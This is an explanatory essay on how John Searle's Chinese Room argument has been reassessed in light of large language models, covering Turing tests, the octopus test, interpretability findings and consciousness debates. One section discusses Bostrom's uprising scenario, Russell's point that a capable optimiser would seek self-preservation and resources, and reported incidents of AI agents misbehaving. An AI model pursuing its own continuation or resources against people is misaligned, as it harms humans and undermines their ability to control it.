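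Searle compared the question about other materials to asking whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. He was still undecided in 2014. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes him at length. He noted that engineers had built artificial hearts without muscle tissue, and said nobody knew how much of the brain's biochemistry was essential. The blog's author concluded that strong AI would be "in business" if none of it was. That goes too far, because a mind might need no biochemistry but still need some other physical process that a program alone doesn't supply.

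The claim about what people would believe is the easiest to check. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents. About two thirds saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experience, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more conscious experience to it. On the stricter question of whether any AI system was already sentient, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025) that about one in five US adults believed so in 2023.

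Most people who answer such questions presumably know that ChatGPT is a program, and many of them have not dismissed the idea that it has a mind. That counts against Searle if he was predicting how people would react. But he also wrote that the belief would be "unwarranted" once we knew how the robot worked, so he may have meant only that reasonable people ought to give it up, which no survey could refute. People can also know that ChatGPT is a program without knowing in detail how it produces its answers, and the robot he imagined was far more like a person than a chatbot is.

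### Whether machines without desires could be dangerous

Searle made his boldest forecast in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review in The New York Review of Books dated 9 October 2014. One of the books he reviewed was *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people might destroy humanity. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) quotes Searle's answer that the prospect of such computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves, is not a real danger". Searle reasoned that computers literally have no motivation, autonomy or agency.

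Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognise, but he thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires. He argued that if we are to fear a machine's malice, the malice has to be real, and that it cannot be real without consciousness. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes these passages from the review.

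The argument begins with the claim that computers are not conscious, which depends on the unproven premise about hardware. Even if that claim is true and a real motive requires consciousness, Searle still had to show that machines without real motives are not dangerous, which is a claim about what machines will do. In the same review, he conceded that behaviour is enough for flying aeroplanes, driving cars and winning at chess, which counts against this claim. If a machine can win at chess without wanting to win, it is hard to see why it could not do harm without wanting to.

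Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, makes this point with a chess program that improves by playing against itself. It may come to favour positions with both rooks on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. Searle would deny that the program desires this, so Häggström calls it a "z-desire" (z for "zombie"), a state that functions as a desire but involves no experience. The program still moves its rooks to the c-file. Häggström also discusses Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. It might form a z-desire to wipe out humanity because people would get in its way, and that would be as dangerous to them as a real desire.

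The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI also quotes, explained how such a conflict could arise. When a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, which may be very bad for us if we care about one of them. A sufficiently capable system would also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both would help with its task. None of this requires malice. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a financial firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty trading software.

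Bostrom had not relied on malice either. He wrote in a footnote that he assumed nothing about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". Unlike Searle, he thought it could, but he considered this irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI points out that Searle did not mention the passage.

Searle's inference could hold if a machine needs humanlike consciousness to plan as well as people do, which MIRI concedes might be true. If computers also cannot be conscious, they could not plan well enough to be dangerous in the way Bostrom feared. But this argument would limit what computers can do, and Searle had always declined to set such a limit. It would also undercut his claim that perfect performance is possible without a mind.

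Searle had written that, for anyone trying to build an artificial brain, behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes are wrong. Hibbard thought he had this backwards. Searle's advice is reasonable for someone who wants to create a mind, but someone who wants to avoid being hurt has to care about the behaviour, whatever produces it. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported that month in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...". People could recognise the misbehaviour without deciding whether the agents had real desires.

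The Chinese Room gives us no reason to dismiss Bostrom's forecast of a machine uprising, but none of this shows that an uprising is likely. The forecast needs separate support, including evidence that machines will become capable enough and that people will fail to control them.

### The critics' forecasts and the Turing test

Some of Searle's critics made predictions too, and recent Turing tests are relevant to several of them. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran two randomised experiments, one with undergraduates and one with people recruited online. Each judge held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real people.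 With the same instruction, they picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time, about as often as the real people. They picked OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which had no persona, 21 per cent of the time.

In 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room because it assumed a program that could pass the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying this was so far beyond the technology of the time "as to amount to science fiction", and asking what anyone could learn from it. He was right about the technology, but his objection was out of date in less than 25 years. It was never a strong reason to ignore the argument, because a thought experiment about what programs could do in principle does not need a program that already exists.

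Kurzweil did better on timing. In a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* that MIRI quotes, he expected a machine to pass the Turing test around 2029. By Jones and Bergen's standard, a machine passed about four years earlier than that, although a longer test with expert judges would be harder.

In his 1999 letter, he also claimed that a program able to answer convincingly would have to be as complex as a human brain. This looks wrong, at least for short conversations. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. Kurzweil later imagined people simulating a brain and put the number of people at a hundred trillion, about 250 times the number of parameters. The comparison is rough because a parameter is not the same thing as a connection between neurons, but the gap is large.

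Kurzweil also claimed in the letter that a competent questioner would quickly expose a machine that did not understand. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* defends a related idea. It replaces the Chinese Room with a simpler room, where it is easier to say exactly what the conversation requires, and argues that nothing could produce even this behaviour without the appropriate mental qualities. If the same is true of ordinary conversation, passing a demanding enough Turing test would prove that a machine understands.

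But a pass cannot show whether Kurzweil's claim is true. He would say that GPT-4.5 fooled the judges because it understood them, at least to some degree. Searle would say that it did so without understanding anything, like the man in the room. Both accounts fit the 73 per cent equally well. To test Kurzweil's claim, we would need a machine that we knew, on other grounds, did not understand, and then see whether judges could tell it from a person.

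Jones and Bergen did something close to this when they tested ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that Searle said in 1980 his argument covered. ELIZA mostly matches keywords and turns the user's own words into replies, and few people on either side would say that it understands. Judges still picked it as the human 23 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that a machine without understanding can pass as human for five minutes with an ordinary questioner. However, Kurzweil had specified a competent questioner, and most judges did identify ELIZA as the machine. The same check is impossible with an LLM, because the two sides disagree about whether it understands.

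## How commentators reassessed Searle after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three years before Searle died, but no comment by him on large language models is known, so the verdicts on them all come from other people. Awwad writes in the obituary *John Searle (1932-2025)* that Searle's career ended before he could comment explicitly on recent AI. His career ended in 2017, after allegations of sexual harassment that led Berkeley to revoke his emeritus title. Awwad thinks, reasonably, that Searle would probably have seen today's systems as impressive symbol manipulation without awareness.

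### Putting an LLM in the room

Schank's team wrote its restaurant scripts by hand, but an LLM gets its rules through training. Its rule book would consist almost entirely of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over an enormous amount of text.

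The man in this version of the room replaces each Chinese token with a list of numbers. Following a short set of English instructions, he multiplies and adds, using the parameters in the book, until he has a score for every token that could come next. He picks a high-scoring token, rolling dice if instructed, adds it to the text and starts again.

A common rule of thumb is that a language model performs two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man in Searle's Chinese room would take about 4,400 years to produce a single token. A reply of 250 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, would take him about 1.1 million years, so Kurzweil was about right when he objected in 1999 that the man would need millions.

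Searle called such numbers irrelevant then, and he would have had the same reason to now. The man in the Chinese room still knows no Chinese after a million years of arithmetic, whether a programmer or a training procedure produced his rule book. Searle's 1999 answer on neural networks would apply here too.

Some critics think we should look at the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room instead of the man following it. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that people outside the room can ask for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567, and no finite book could list every answer. Even with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible 100-word conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Choi concludes that a working book must contain general methods for handling questions its author never considered,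 and that the intelligence is therefore in the book.

Searle could accept most of this, since he never said that the rule book was a table of stored answers. Choi also says that somebody who understood Chinese had to write the book, so Searle could easily reply that the only understanding was the author's. That reply is harder to give about an LLM, because nobody worked out its rules. Searle would have to credit the understanding to the millions of people who wrote the training text, none of whom set out to write a rule book.

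### Understanding as performance

Replacing the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room with learned numbers may or may not change his conclusion, depending on what "understanding" means. Recent commentators have used the word to mean using language skillfully, having an internal model of what words are about, or consciously grasping what words mean. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that an LLM may lack understanding on accounts that require a satisfactory model of the world.

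In his revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Chinese Room, David Cole suggests that if models diagnose disease better than doctors and argue law better than lawyers, it looks like "sour grapes" to insist that they understand nothing. If they also use language as well as people do in every context, the "real" understanding they supposedly lack would be "undetectable, causally inert, and irrelevant". Cole was already a critic of Searle, having developed the virtual mind reply.

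Cole did not think that AI had reached this point. In 2024, ChatGPT said when asked that it understood English words, but when asked about Searle, it said that his argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Cole thought that a system that argued like this would fail a Turing test, though later systems might not have the problem. GPT-4.5 passed one in 2025. Neither of ChatGPT's answers is good evidence about whether it understood. Searle had said that he could program his computer to print "I am conscious", and a computer can be programmed to print a denial too.

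Searle also had an answer to the charge of irrelevance, since the man in the room knows that he understands English but not Chinese, even if nobody outside can tell. Cole's conclusion is stronger if the question is only what a machine can do for us than if it is whether the machine has a mind.

Choi proposes to define knowledge by performance, so that a system "knows" a subject if it can give an unlimited number of independent correct answers while its description stays the same length. A short program that multiplies numbers of any size meets this standard, but a circuit that needs more parts for longer numbers does not. Choi claims that this refutes Searle's third premise, that syntax is insufficient for semantics, wherever we can specify which answers are correct. But Choi gets this result by defining meaning as an arrangement of functions that produces correct outputs. Searle thought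 a calculator could produce correct outputs without having any thoughts about numbers, so he would reject the definition.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, defended LLMs at a public debate on 25 March 2025, described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). He said that benchmarks do not show understanding and that people can judge it only by probing a system in conversation. He called understanding a continuum and suggested asking whether a chatbot has helped *you* to understand something. That is a useful question about a tool, but Searle asked whether the computer itself understands.

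His opponent, the computational linguist Emily Bender, said that machine understanding is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden. She argued that giving a model text and examining the text it produces tests only how closely it models its training data. She was right that secrecy makes it hard to tell reasoning from recall. However, a model cannot simply recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so solving one would be better evidence of reasoning than answering familiar test questions.

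Bubeck said that LLMs might make breakthroughs in mathematics, but that people would not accept these breakthroughs until they fully understood them. The second part is doubtful. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step by its form alone, so they can have good reason to accept a proof before they understand it. Searle had already granted that a machine could perform perfectly, so he would not have seen any of this as a threat to his claim.

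### Understanding as a model of the world

Bender and Alexander Koller had published the best-known successor to the Chinese Room, the "octopus test", in 2020. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) retells it, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, because it has never had any contact with the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that no system trained only on the form of language can learn meaning, however large it becomes.

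Unlike the man in Searle's room, the octopus is eventually found out, so this part of the story can be checked against evidence. It has turned out to be a poor forecast about LLMs. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas an LLM's training text includes a great deal about bears, and a model can recombine what it has learned to deal with new requests. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3, an early LLM, a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a grid drawn with text. It then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled the link between words and directions.

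Many newer models also process images, and some can take actions. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, though they note that most of the feedback still reaches the model as text.

Bender and Koller's claim that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone does not depend on the bear example. Some philosophers and scientists reply that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. People understand prime numbers and quarks, for example, without perceiving them. Others point out that we can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because we belong to a community that uses the name, and LLMs may be able to refer to things through the same community. Researchers were already divided before ChatGPT.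 In a 2022 survey of people working on language technology, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues against Searle that an LLM's map of the relations between words is a form of semantics. It compares this map to a chart of deadliness and speed, where a rattlesnake might sit at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). An LLM places words in a similar space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree". The essay adds that models which can also recognise an apple through a phone camera connect the word to the fruit. It concludes that Searle's classic argument is dead, though his belief that computers cannot understand might still be true.

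The essay is right that an LLM contains much more than rules for swapping symbols. But Searle never specified what was in his rule book, and the man could work with this map too. The coordinates for "tiger" would be just more figures to him, and so would the signals from the camera, which was Searle's answer to the robot reply. The map refutes Searle only if meaning can consist of relations among internal states and links to the world, even when the man doesn't know about them. Nonzero sets consciousness aside and defines understanding by how a system processes information, so it assumes much of what Searle denied.

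Researchers can at least check whether the internal structure exists. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews work that looks for "features", patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular things or properties. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to mentions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore helped to produce the model's answers.

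Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported a result closer to Searle's example. When researchers asked a later Claude model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same internal features for all three, then answered in the language of the question. Searle had said that a Chinese subsystem in his head would be nothing like the English one. In this model, the processing of the two languages partly overlaps, although Searle could still say that the model understands neither.

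Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has the first if it unites different descriptions of a thing in one feature, the second if it connects features into facts and tracks changes, and the third if it finds a compact rule behind many facts. Some small models memorise their training examples for a long time, then suddenly begin to solve new ones, usually as their internal workings become simpler. Beckmann and Queloz add that models also rely on crude shortcuts, so it is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a given task.

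There is good evidence that language models use shortcuts. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. Other models defined an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to produce one. An earlier complaint, repeated in Nonzero, was that a model could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. This turns out to concern how training stores facts, because models easily reverse such facts when they appear in the conversation.

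Sceptics interpret the same mixture differently. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Yildirim and Paul credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but not with grounded, conceptual understanding. The disagreement is partly about how much structure understanding requires. On the evidence so far, LLMs have some of the internal organisation needed for understanding in this second sense, but unevenly. For language, most of the evidence that models use such structure comes from narrow tasks.

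### Understanding as conscious grasp

None of these experiments tests whether the model is conscious. Searle later tied understanding closely to consciousness, and he has recent allies on this point. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

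In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes the computational roles that states play in a brain from the biological mechanisms that fill those roles. AI is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if the roles matter most, but a worse one if the mechanisms matter. Block thinks most discussion of AI has neglected the possibility that the mechanisms matter, though he does not claim to have proved it.

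Block was also one of the first to make the systems reply to Searle. His positions are compatible, because a whole system might understand Chinese without having any experiences. In 1978 he had already imagined the people of China telephoning one another in a pattern that matched a brain's activity, and asked whether they could collectively be in pain.

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, gives a functionalist answer, based on what mental states do. It uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, and access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly depend on neither, and that any consciousness they do need is access consciousness, which current models can reproduce. This does not challenge Seth's view of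 experience. It answers Searle only if people can understand something without the felt experience of understanding it. Searle's later account of meaning allows this only if the understanding could become conscious.

A bolder functionalist would say that the models have experiences too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came close to this view in a June 2025 lecture. Kalvapalle (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, reports his view that LLMs understand language, can have subjective experience and are "quite close to" people in consciousness. His former student Nick Frosst, who co-founded the AI company Cohere, placed LLMs between a rock and a tree in consciousness. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips gives some support to the idea that a machine could be conscious, but it concerns a detailed copy of a brain, not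 an LLM.

*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses the Chinese Room to mark the limits of symbol manipulation without ruling out machine consciousness. It warns that we might miss a conscious system by insisting that it only acts as if it knows Chinese.

### Who changed their minds

Most of these verdicts restate positions people already held. The philosopher Mark Bishop, who had co-edited a book of essays on the Chinese Room in 2002, argued on the podcast Pondering AI that ChatGPT understands nothing. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?*, published after Searle's death, holds that the room and Searle's concept of intentionality show how AI computation differs from human thought. In November 2024, Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* dismissed the argument as proving nothing useful about AI, but allowed that Searle may have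 been right about artificial consciousness. Many of the post's objections concern details such as the room's door, and a commenter pointed out that the post had described the wrong set-up.

Punya Mishra, who writes about education and technology, changed his mind. In *We Are All Living in Searle's Chinese Room*, he recalls that at school he found Douglas Hofstadter's optimism about AI compelling. Hofstadter thought meaning could emerge from a complex enough system of symbols. Shortly after Searle's death, Mishra wrote that Searle "might have been right all along", because LLMs reproduce style well but handle substance badly.

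That is a weak reason for siding with Searle, because his argument would apply equally to a machine that was excellent with substance. It also makes Mishra's new view depend on failures that later models may not have. His other reason doesn't depend on them. He thinks that people who talk to chatbots supply the meaning themselves, even when they know how the program works, as they did with ELIZA in the 1960s. Mishra calls this a twist on Searle, but Searle had already written in 1980 that any intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them.
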